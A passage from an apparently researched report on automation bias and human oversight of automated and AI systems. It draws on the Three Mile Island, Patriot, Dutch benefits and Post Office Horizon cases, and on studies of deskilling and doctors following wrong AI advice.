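| Aggregation | Merges many facts into one | Dates, sums and past claims become the number 82 | The separate values and their weights |
| Substitution | Shows one fact in place of another | The stored date stands in for the date of the flood | A second source for the fact itself |
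| Delay | Shows facts after they have changed | The officer reads yesterday's version of the file | A time stamp and a newer reading |

One layer can do several of these things at once. A written summary, whether by a clerk or an AI system, both filters and aggregates. Substitution is usually the hardest to notice because it leaves no visible gap on the screen.

### A light that showed a command

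On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. An indicator light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent.

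The plant added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, as the President's Commission notes elsewhere in its report. The light was supposed to be an improvement, but it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. Because a working valve closes on command, the light would have been right whenever the valve worked. Normal operation therefore could not have shown the operators that the light was unable to reveal a stuck valve.

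The plant also had no instrument that measured the depth of water over the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. With the valve stuck open, that level rose while the core was losing water. The operators feared that the system was overfilling and cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that leaving the supply alone would have prevented damage to the core, even with the valve open.

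The operators had other evidence, which the commission says they did not heed. The pipe below the valve was hot, for example, but the valve had already been leaking for some time, so they could attribute the heat to the leak. The rest of the control room made it hard to work out what was happening. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed.

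The problem with the alarms was too little filtering. Someone who must find one warning among 100 may be no better off than someone whose screen has left it out. This difficulty also makes it hard to say whether the operators made a commission error, which requires contrary evidence to be available. The evidence of the hot pipe was available in the sense that an operator could read the pipe's temperature. It is less clear whether an indicator on the back of a panel counts as available during an emergency.

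People had also filtered information before it reached the control room. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the pressuriser level also misled the operators. Someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident had no serious consequences, although the reactor was running at only 9% of its power. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

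### A symbol on a radar screen

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, and both men on board died.

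The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports an RAF board of inquiry's finding that engineers had based the software's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a jet beginning its descent could meet them. A symbol cannot show how good the match was, so a poor match would have looked the same as a perfect one. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the Patriot crew had waited. But the army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system.

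The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also had no wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder (the device that answers the query). And they lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted version of the query that all coalition aircraft used.

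The Tornado's crew also relied on a layer. Their transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked at the proper times that the switches were in the right position. As at Three Mile Island, he could see the command but not whether the equipment had carried it out. A missile unit that routinely tested the transponders of departing aircraft had reported no fault, yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's had answered any query during the mission.

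US Central Command also investigated. It concluded that a transponder failure had caused the misidentification and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news report. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The longer list is more useful for preventing a repetition, because transponders will always fail sometimes.

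People can easily underestimate how often such a symbol will be wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The units also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is only about one mistake per 20,000 flights, but two of the 11 objects the units fired at, or 18%, were friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a substantial share of even a very accurate classifier's few alarms will be false. The crew could not have learned this from the symbol, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

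Patriot missiles destroyed the second of those aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. According to Central Command's summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and reported it to a command centre, which accepted the classification. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators at all three sites more confident that they were tracking a real missile.

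Agreement between sources is valuable only if they do not share a fault. Suppose two radars each misidentify one aircraft in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will misidentify the same aircraft once in 10,000 times. If half of each radar's mistakes have a common cause, both will be wrong about once in 200 times, or 50 times as often. The two batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the operators should have trusted the agreement between them less than they did.

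In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account of how the incident ended. He attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference. Central Command says the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched, but according to Hawley, the officer in charge only ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready.

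If Hawley is right, the officer no longer realised what his own order would do. Layers can separate people from the effects of their actions as well as from the facts. A second look will not help much if the checker does not know that the next step is irreversible. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. How far an institution should blame the person at the end of such a chain is partly a legal question.

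### A score without reasons

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a risk classification model to select childcare benefit applications, both new ones and changes to existing ones, for an official to examine by hand. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the model's indicators from past experience, and the weight of each indicator changed over time. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the official received no information about why an application's score was high.

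Suppose, as an invented example, that an application gets 40 points for claiming many hours of childcare, 30 for a recent change and 30 if the applicant is not a Dutch citizen. One family claims many hours and has just changed its details. In another, the applicant claims many hours and is not a Dutch citizen. Both score 70. The official could settle any doubts about the first family by checking its invoices and the change. The second family got 30 of its points for citizenship, and nothing in its childcare records could settle a doubt based on that. But the official sees 70 both times and cannot tell from the score which facts produced it.

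Citizenship was one of the indicators until 2018. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the office's use of applicants' nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who would have objected to the indicator had no occasion to, because it appeared on the screen only as part of a total.

The model also filtered the files that reached officials. Suppose that there are 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign applicants, that 5% of each group make mistakes, and that the model sends officials 2% of the Dutch applications and 10% of the foreign ones. The officials will find ten mistakes among the Dutch applicants and 50 among the foreign ones. Even if they judge every file perfectly, they may conclude that foreigners make more mistakes and that the model is good at finding them. They could discover the truth by comparing the share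 of checked files with mistakes, which is the same for both groups, or by checking some applications at random, but someone working through a queue wouldn't naturally think to do either.

The model was only one part of a larger scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. Investigators also picked out families through their childminding agencies, and the authorities interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost parents a whole year's benefit. An official who knew exactly why a family had a high score might still have demanded all the money back, so it would be wrong to blame the whole scandal on officials who trusted the score.

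### Accounts that their keeper could not open

The Patriot crew and the Dutch officials had no particular reason to doubt what they saw, but many of the people who ran Britain's local post offices had a very good reason, because they knew they had not stolen anything.

From 1999, the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches as independent contractors, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually required the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. The Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters, 736 of them wrongly, according to Kahn and colleagues.

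In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court case *Bates v Post Office* that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu employees could alter those accounts remotely. One fault affected a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, so the accounts were wrong by £24,000.

A sub-postmaster could count the money in the till and compare it with printed reports of the branch's transactions. The comparison could show that the two disagreed, but not why. Fujitsu held the detailed records that might have explained the difference, and the sub-postmaster could not examine them. Any check that only compares two sources has this weakness. To find out which figure is wrong, someone has to trace at least one of them back to its origin. The Post Office usually assumed that Horizon was right, so it treated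 mismatches that could have exposed the fault as evidence of theft.

Filtering made this assumption easier to maintain. Many sub-postmasters later recalled that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. Hundreds of unexplained shortfalls in branches run by people with clean records suggest a common cause, but each sub-postmaster could see only their own branch, and a single shortfall may well be theft or carelessness.

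Kahn and colleagues present the affair as a notable case of automation bias, because people accepted the system's errors despite substantial contrary evidence. That may describe some of the investigators, managers and lawyers, but not the sub-postmasters who protested that the figures were wrong. It is also too generous to the Post Office as an institution, which concealed contrary evidence rather than merely neglecting to look for it. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to disclose them to defendants.

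### The "moral buffer"

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued that interfaces can also weaken a person's sense of responsibility. In papers on weapons and decision-support systems in the 2000s, she called this effect a "moral buffer". A person who follows a computer's recommendation and selects a target on a tidy screen may feel distant from the people the weapon will hit and feel that the computer shares responsibility for the choice.

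This loss differs from the four in the table, and either can occur without the other. A claims officer might have the whole file and still feel that the score had made the decision. The sub-postmasters had the opposite problem. They could not see how Horizon had produced its figures but had to answer for them with their savings, and some went to prison. The remedies also differ, because showing the officer more documents will not make her feel responsible, and a stronger sense of responsibility will not help a sub-postmaster find a software fault.

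We can't infer a moral buffer from a bad outcome. The Patriot crew believed a missile would hit them within a minute. Someone who felt fully responsible for the decision would very probably have fired too, so the missing information is enough to explain what the crew did.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram described the best-known experiments on moral distance in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). He instructed volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the man was in another room and could only pound on the wall, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level. When they could also hear him protest, 25 of 40 did. The number fell to 16 when he was in the same room, and to 12 when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

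The volunteers learned much more about what they were doing to the man when they could hear his protests in the second condition, but this hardly changed how many of them continued. Sharing a room with him made a larger difference. This suggests that closeness can matter in ways that information alone does not, although the sight of someone in pain is also information. The result supports Cummings only indirectly, because Milgram's volunteers took orders from a person, not a computer. He also measured whether they would obey, while a buffer that matters for oversight would have to make people check less.

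The experiments on automation address that question more directly but are less conclusive. In Skitka and Mosier's studies, people who felt responsible tended to make fewer errors, but making pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. These results provide little evidence that an interface reduces checking by changing how responsible people feel.

A better test would give two groups the same evidence on the same screen and vary only whether the computer or the person appeared to make the decision. If people opened fewer files when the computer appeared to decide, loss of information could not explain the difference. The experimenters would still have to rule out that people had judged the computer more competent than themselves.

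### What instruments make visible

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes workers who had moved from direct to indirect contact with their work. In the pulp mills she visited, experienced men had judged the pulp by its feel and smell as they walked among the machines. Their employers then moved them into control rooms, where they followed the same process as numbers on a screen. Some found it hard to believe that the numbers corresponded to anything real. The men had to learn to reason from symbols about events they could no longer sense.

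Zuboff's evidence came largely from interviews and observation. It is good evidence of how the workers experienced the change, but it does not show whether they missed more faults afterwards. She did not conclude that the mills should return to the old way of working. She pointed out that a computer system that automates a process also generates information about it, which she called "informating". A worker at a screen cannot feel the pulp as a worker beside the machine can, but he can compare conditions throughout the mill and see how a change at one stage affects the next. Whether he gains from this depends partly on whether managers give him the data and teach him to interpret it.

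For many tasks, the person checking never had direct contact with the facts, so the layer did not take it away. Nobody can look into a running reactor to see how much water covers the core, and part of the trouble at Three Mile Island was that the plant had no instrument to measure this. Investigators later learned a great deal from a data recorder that the manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's startup and never removed. People also can't spot a ballistic missile in time by looking at the sky. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine Patriot engagements against Iraqi missiles had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

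People who read the instruments themselves can also get it wrong. In 1988, the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The navy had trained them to rely on their own judgement more than Patriot crews did. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was military and descending.

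The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of how much an overseer has lost. A long chain may be safe, but only if she can both trace an output back to the readings behind it and compare those readings with a source that would not fail for the same reason. The second Patriot battery offered a comparison but could make the same mistake as the first. The sub-postmasters could count their cash independently but could not trace Horizon's figure. A list of reasons beside the Dutch risk score would have let an official trace the score and perhaps notice the citizenship indicator, but only the family's own records could show whether a claim was correct.

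An independent source can have layers of its own. A sensor on the relief valve at Three Mile Island could also have broken, as could a flow meter in the pipe below it, but the valve's failure to obey a command would not by itself have made either one wrong. The overseer can sometimes check the second source before an emergency, which may leave only a minute to spare. After the loss of the Tornado, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange a test signal with a control authority soon after take-off. A crew with a dead transponder would then learn of the fault from someone who had not received the signal, while there was still time to use the procedures for flying without a transponder.

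## What happens to human skill and awareness as the system does more?

A Tornado crew who learned in time that their transponder had failed would still have had to follow the procedures for flying without one. Pilots rarely practice these procedures because transponders usually work. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this problem is general, because automation leaves people with the rare and difficult interventions while taking away the everyday work that would have prepared them.

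### The work that is left over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was mainly concerned with industrial plants. She wrote that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to do without one, but leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Nobody has chosen these tasks because people are good at them.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may be a novice again when he takes over. If the readings then swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his corrections. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, and he then needs more skill than usual.

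He will probably also know less about the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to a sudden alarm gets no such preparation. Skill and awareness fade at different speeds. A claims officer might take years to forget how to spot a forged receipt, but if software sorts the claims, she can lose track of the day's work within an hour. Practice would help her keep the skill, but to follow the day's claims she needs information and time to read it.

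Bainbridge thought monitoring was an "impossible task" in some plants, because the company had installed a computer to make better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to judge whether those decisions were right. She also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Parasuraman's volunteers could monitor well when it was their only task, but their software failed often, so they had plenty to find.

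Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Bainbridge relied on other people's research and ran no experiments. Some of her argument is hard to test, such as her concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were "riding on their skills" from earlier manual work, which their successors would not have. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training. A manager could easily see that success as a reason to spend less.

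### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness most likely because they had shifted from actively working out what to do to passively taking in the system's output.

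In later slides, Endsley divided the problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding the state it is in. If the insurer's scoring program crashes with an error message, the officer only has to work out which claims need attention. If it keeps producing plausible scores from misread dates, she also has to notice that something is wrong.

More automation does not always reduce awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, compared different ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. Awareness tended to be better when the computer did more. Perhaps automation frees attention, which people can use to understand the situation or to do something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that when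 people in automated cars turned to other tasks, their awareness fell below that of ordinary drivers. This happened both with cruise control that adjusts speed to the traffic and with more complete automation.

### A state or an instruction

A claims screen could show "loss dated four days after cover began" or "refer to investigation". Both depend on the same misread date, but only the description might remind the officer that the customer rang in May. It also leaves her to decide what to do.

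Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared these two kinds of display with 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display with information about the icing on their aircraft, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding to it. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft encountered ice. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the pilot used the autopilot.

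Accurate information from either a status display or a command display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one. Wrong information especially hurt performance with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

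Each group had only nine pilots, so the exact size of the difference deserves little weight. A status display is still a layer between the pilot and the facts, and a wrong status also misled pilots. Its likely advantage is that a pilot who has to choose an action may notice that the diagnosis does not fit how the aircraft is handling.

### Eighteen experiments together

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it also took over later ones, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and near zero if there is no trend. The averages were as follows:

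| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve ordinary performance but leave people worse at taking over. The researchers compared this to felling trees, since taller trees fall farther. They found no medium level of automation with the benefits but not the drawbacks. The workload trend was weak enough to be due to chance, and in two experiments people reported a heavier workload with more automation.

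These correlations show the direction of an effect, not its size. A change that doubled people's errors and one that raised them by a tenth could get the same rank if both were statistically significant. The awareness measure also included omission and commission errors, so we cannot use the fourth row to determine whether losing awareness causes those errors.

Onnasch and colleagues suggested that the losses become marked when a system moves from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. However, their table has breakdown results for only two of the six, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, so the evidence for placing the boundary there is much weaker than −0.90 makes it look.

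The pilot study gives some independent support, though it concerned wrong information rather than a breakdown. People know they have to take over when automation stops, but wrong advice can look just like good advice. Removing the instruction may not protect people from a diagnosis they do not check, and it made no clear difference in Manzey's space-capsule simulation.

Researchers also disagree about how designers can use such results. Kaber was concerned that individual experiments on levels of automation had produced inconsistent trends. In response, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because its behaviour emerges from the system as a whole. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off he helped identify in the meta-analysis, and argues that adjusting the model can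 address some of Kaber's concerns. The participants were students in 14 of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments. It seems reasonable to use the trade-off to decide what to test in a real control room, but not to forecast how many errors people will make there.

### Doctors on days without AI

Most of these experiments lasted hours, too short to show whether people lose skills over months. Longer-term evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctors watch.

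*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. After its introduction, the centres used the software on some days but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

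With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the later period. This was 3.1 percentage points lower than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. It was 2.9 points higher than their unassisted rate in the later period, so anyone who had started measuring after the software arrived would have concluded that it improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues point out that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted performance had already declined. An employer who wants an unassisted baseline should therefore measure it before introducing the system.

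But the low rate with AI also suggests that a change in patients or workload may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or if busier doctors hurried, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking and did not know why 37% of patients were examined.

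The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, but chance could explain the difference between the two groups. Rates fell most at centres where they had initially been high, as we would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the finding as an early signal and identifies no other direct evidence of such a loss in medicine.

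Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Someone with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. Doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and looked less carefully when there were none. Such a change in attention might reverse quickly.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that followed doctors after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, and divided the doctors by whether they had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies:

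| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group, and suggest that any loss like the one reported in Poland may be temporary. This would fit either a change in attention or AI having caused no loss in Poland.

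The Norwegian results don't rule out a smaller lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had gained months of ordinary experience that could have hidden a decline. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than five millimetres. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths missed there may have been mostly small ones that the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

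There is little support here so far for Bainbridge's concern about later generations. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better without it than doctors who trained conventionally. Marks on a video may teach a beginner where to look, which a fraud score without reasons could not do for a claims officer. But the study was retrospective and included six doctors, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

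*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes measuring how fast skill changes by testing people periodically without AI and dividing the change in performance by the time between tests. The paper tests its measures only in a computer simulation. The Polish study shows why this rate would be hard to interpret at work, where patients and workload can also change between tests.

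### When to show the state

For a system that is sometimes wrong, the choice between a state and an instruction depends on how often it is wrong and what each display costs. Let *p* be the share of wrong outputs, *G* the average benefit of giving an instruction instead of a state when the system is right, and *C* the additional loss from doing so when it is wrong. If both displays are wrong equally often, showing the state is better on average when

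p × C > (1 − p) × G, or p > G / (G + C).

In an invented example, showing officers an instruction instead of a description saves £1 of their time on each claim the system gets right, but loses £49 on each claim it gets wrong, because officers catch fewer of the errors. The description is then better if the system is wrong on more than 2% of claims. If the loss were £999, the threshold would be 0.1%. An insurer would have to find its own figures by testing both displays.

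The benefit *G* is mostly saved time, which matters more in some jobs than in others. An officer who spends an extra minute on a claim delays a payment slightly, while a pilot close to the ground may not have a minute. Bainbridge wrote, however, that people react more slowly when following advice than when they can work out the sequence of actions themselves. So an instruction should save the most time for someone who does not know what the state implies, and a person who always follows instructions gets little practice at working that out.

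For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. With slightly more time, operators could use responses they had practised until they were automatic. A status display is most useful when people have several minutes to think, know how to respond, and can compare the displayed status with other information. The claims officer has enough time if her quota allows it, but she still needs the invoice to make that comparison.

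## How often do trained people follow wrong AI advice, and is the effect peculiar to machines?

A claims officer who has the invoice can compare it with the score on her screen. Similarly, a doctor can listen to a patient's heart and compare what she hears with an AI system's classification of the same sound. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use such comparisons when the system gradually stops working.

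### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they also saw two pictures of the sound and an AI system's verdict. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but had edited its verdicts by hand. The edited verdicts were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

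Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answers. Their first answers serve as an unassisted baseline.

Participants' final answers fell from 81% correct in the first block of ten sounds to 58% in the last. The unassisted answers did not get significantly worse, so tiredness or harder recordings probably do not explain the drop. In the last three blocks, participants caught some of the AI's mistakes but adopted others, so they did better than the AI would have done alone but worse than people did unassisted.

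In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake matched the AI's verdict. Participants agreed with about four of its ten verdicts, though they would have made some of those mistakes without it. Those who answered before seeing the verdict got 52% right, which is close to chance, while those who saw the verdict first got 65%. The researchers had expected the opposite, because making people record their own answer first is a common remedy for over-reliance.

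In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also deliberately showed pictures from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken down. They caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong verdicts. But the group that answered first saw the same mismatched pictures while answering alone, and its unassisted accuracy held steady. The wrong verdicts therefore look like the main cause, at least in that group.

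After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

It may seem astonishing that so few people noticed a system going from 90% to 0%, but the procedure gave participants no feedback on their answers. Suppose a doctor judges 80% of heart sounds correctly by herself, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system really is 96% accurate, the two will disagree about 22% of sounds, and the system will be right in 86% of those disagreements. A doctor who believes the 96% therefore has good reason to defer. As the system fails, she will disagree with it more often:

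| The system's real accuracy | Share of sounds on which they disagree | Share of disagreements in which the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 22% | 86% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% |

The middle column contains her main clue. But someone who disagrees with a supposedly excellent system on eight out of ten sounds could conclude that either the system or she herself is failing.

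Some participants seem to have doubted themselves. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unassisted answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues report that this confidence fell faster than trust in the AI, because it was clearly lower by the third block and trust only by the fourth. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because trust ratings varied much more from person to person, so a fall in trust would take longer to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, confidence in the final answers and trust fell by almost the same amount on a five-point scale, from 3.39 to 3.04 and from 3.40 to 3.03 respectively. The researchers call their interpretation tentative.

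The paper calls its participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents practising under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. The study found no difference in results by experience, but with only 11 experienced doctors it could have missed a moderate one.

The researchers collected their data between October 2023 and May 2024. The age of the data matters less than it would in a test of the AI products of the time, because the researchers chose the verdicts themselves. Of the things that could affect the results, doctors' familiarity with AI has probably changed the most since then. The setting was also artificial, as participants knew only the patient's sex, age group and where on the chest the recording was made. A real malfunction might be subtler than a fall to 0% within 40 cases, and so harder to notice.

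### Doctors who had learned to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

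In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for half the physicians. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, with similar rates in both groups.

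Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which recommendations each participant had received. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations also reduced how often physicians put the correct diagnosis first, from 90.5% of cases to 76.1%.

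The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, three of which contained no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. The effect of one wrong recommendation is therefore probably larger than 14 points.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the difference in scores combines harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Suppose physicians working alone would have scored 75%. Correct recommendations would then have raised scores by about ten points, and flawed ones would have lowered them by less than two. If physicians would have scored 84% alone, nearly all of the difference would be harm from wrong advice. The two cases have very different implications for a hospital deciding whether to offer its doctors such a tool.

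We also can't tell from this trial whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it. But 20 hours of training and the option of ignoring the AI were not enough to protect them from its errors.

### Correct answers that people abandon

Experimenters can avoid counting mistakes that people would have made anyway by recording each person's judgement before showing them the AI's. They then count how often people abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Medical researchers call such a switch "accepting a negative consultation".

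Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time with an AI's estimates. In each session they judged half the images under time pressure.

Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI, but its wrong estimates overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review of decision-support systems in medicine that found rates between 6% and 11%, so the problem is older than current AI. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from such systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. That is a relative increase, so doctors who would otherwise make 20 mistakes in 100 judgements would make about 25.

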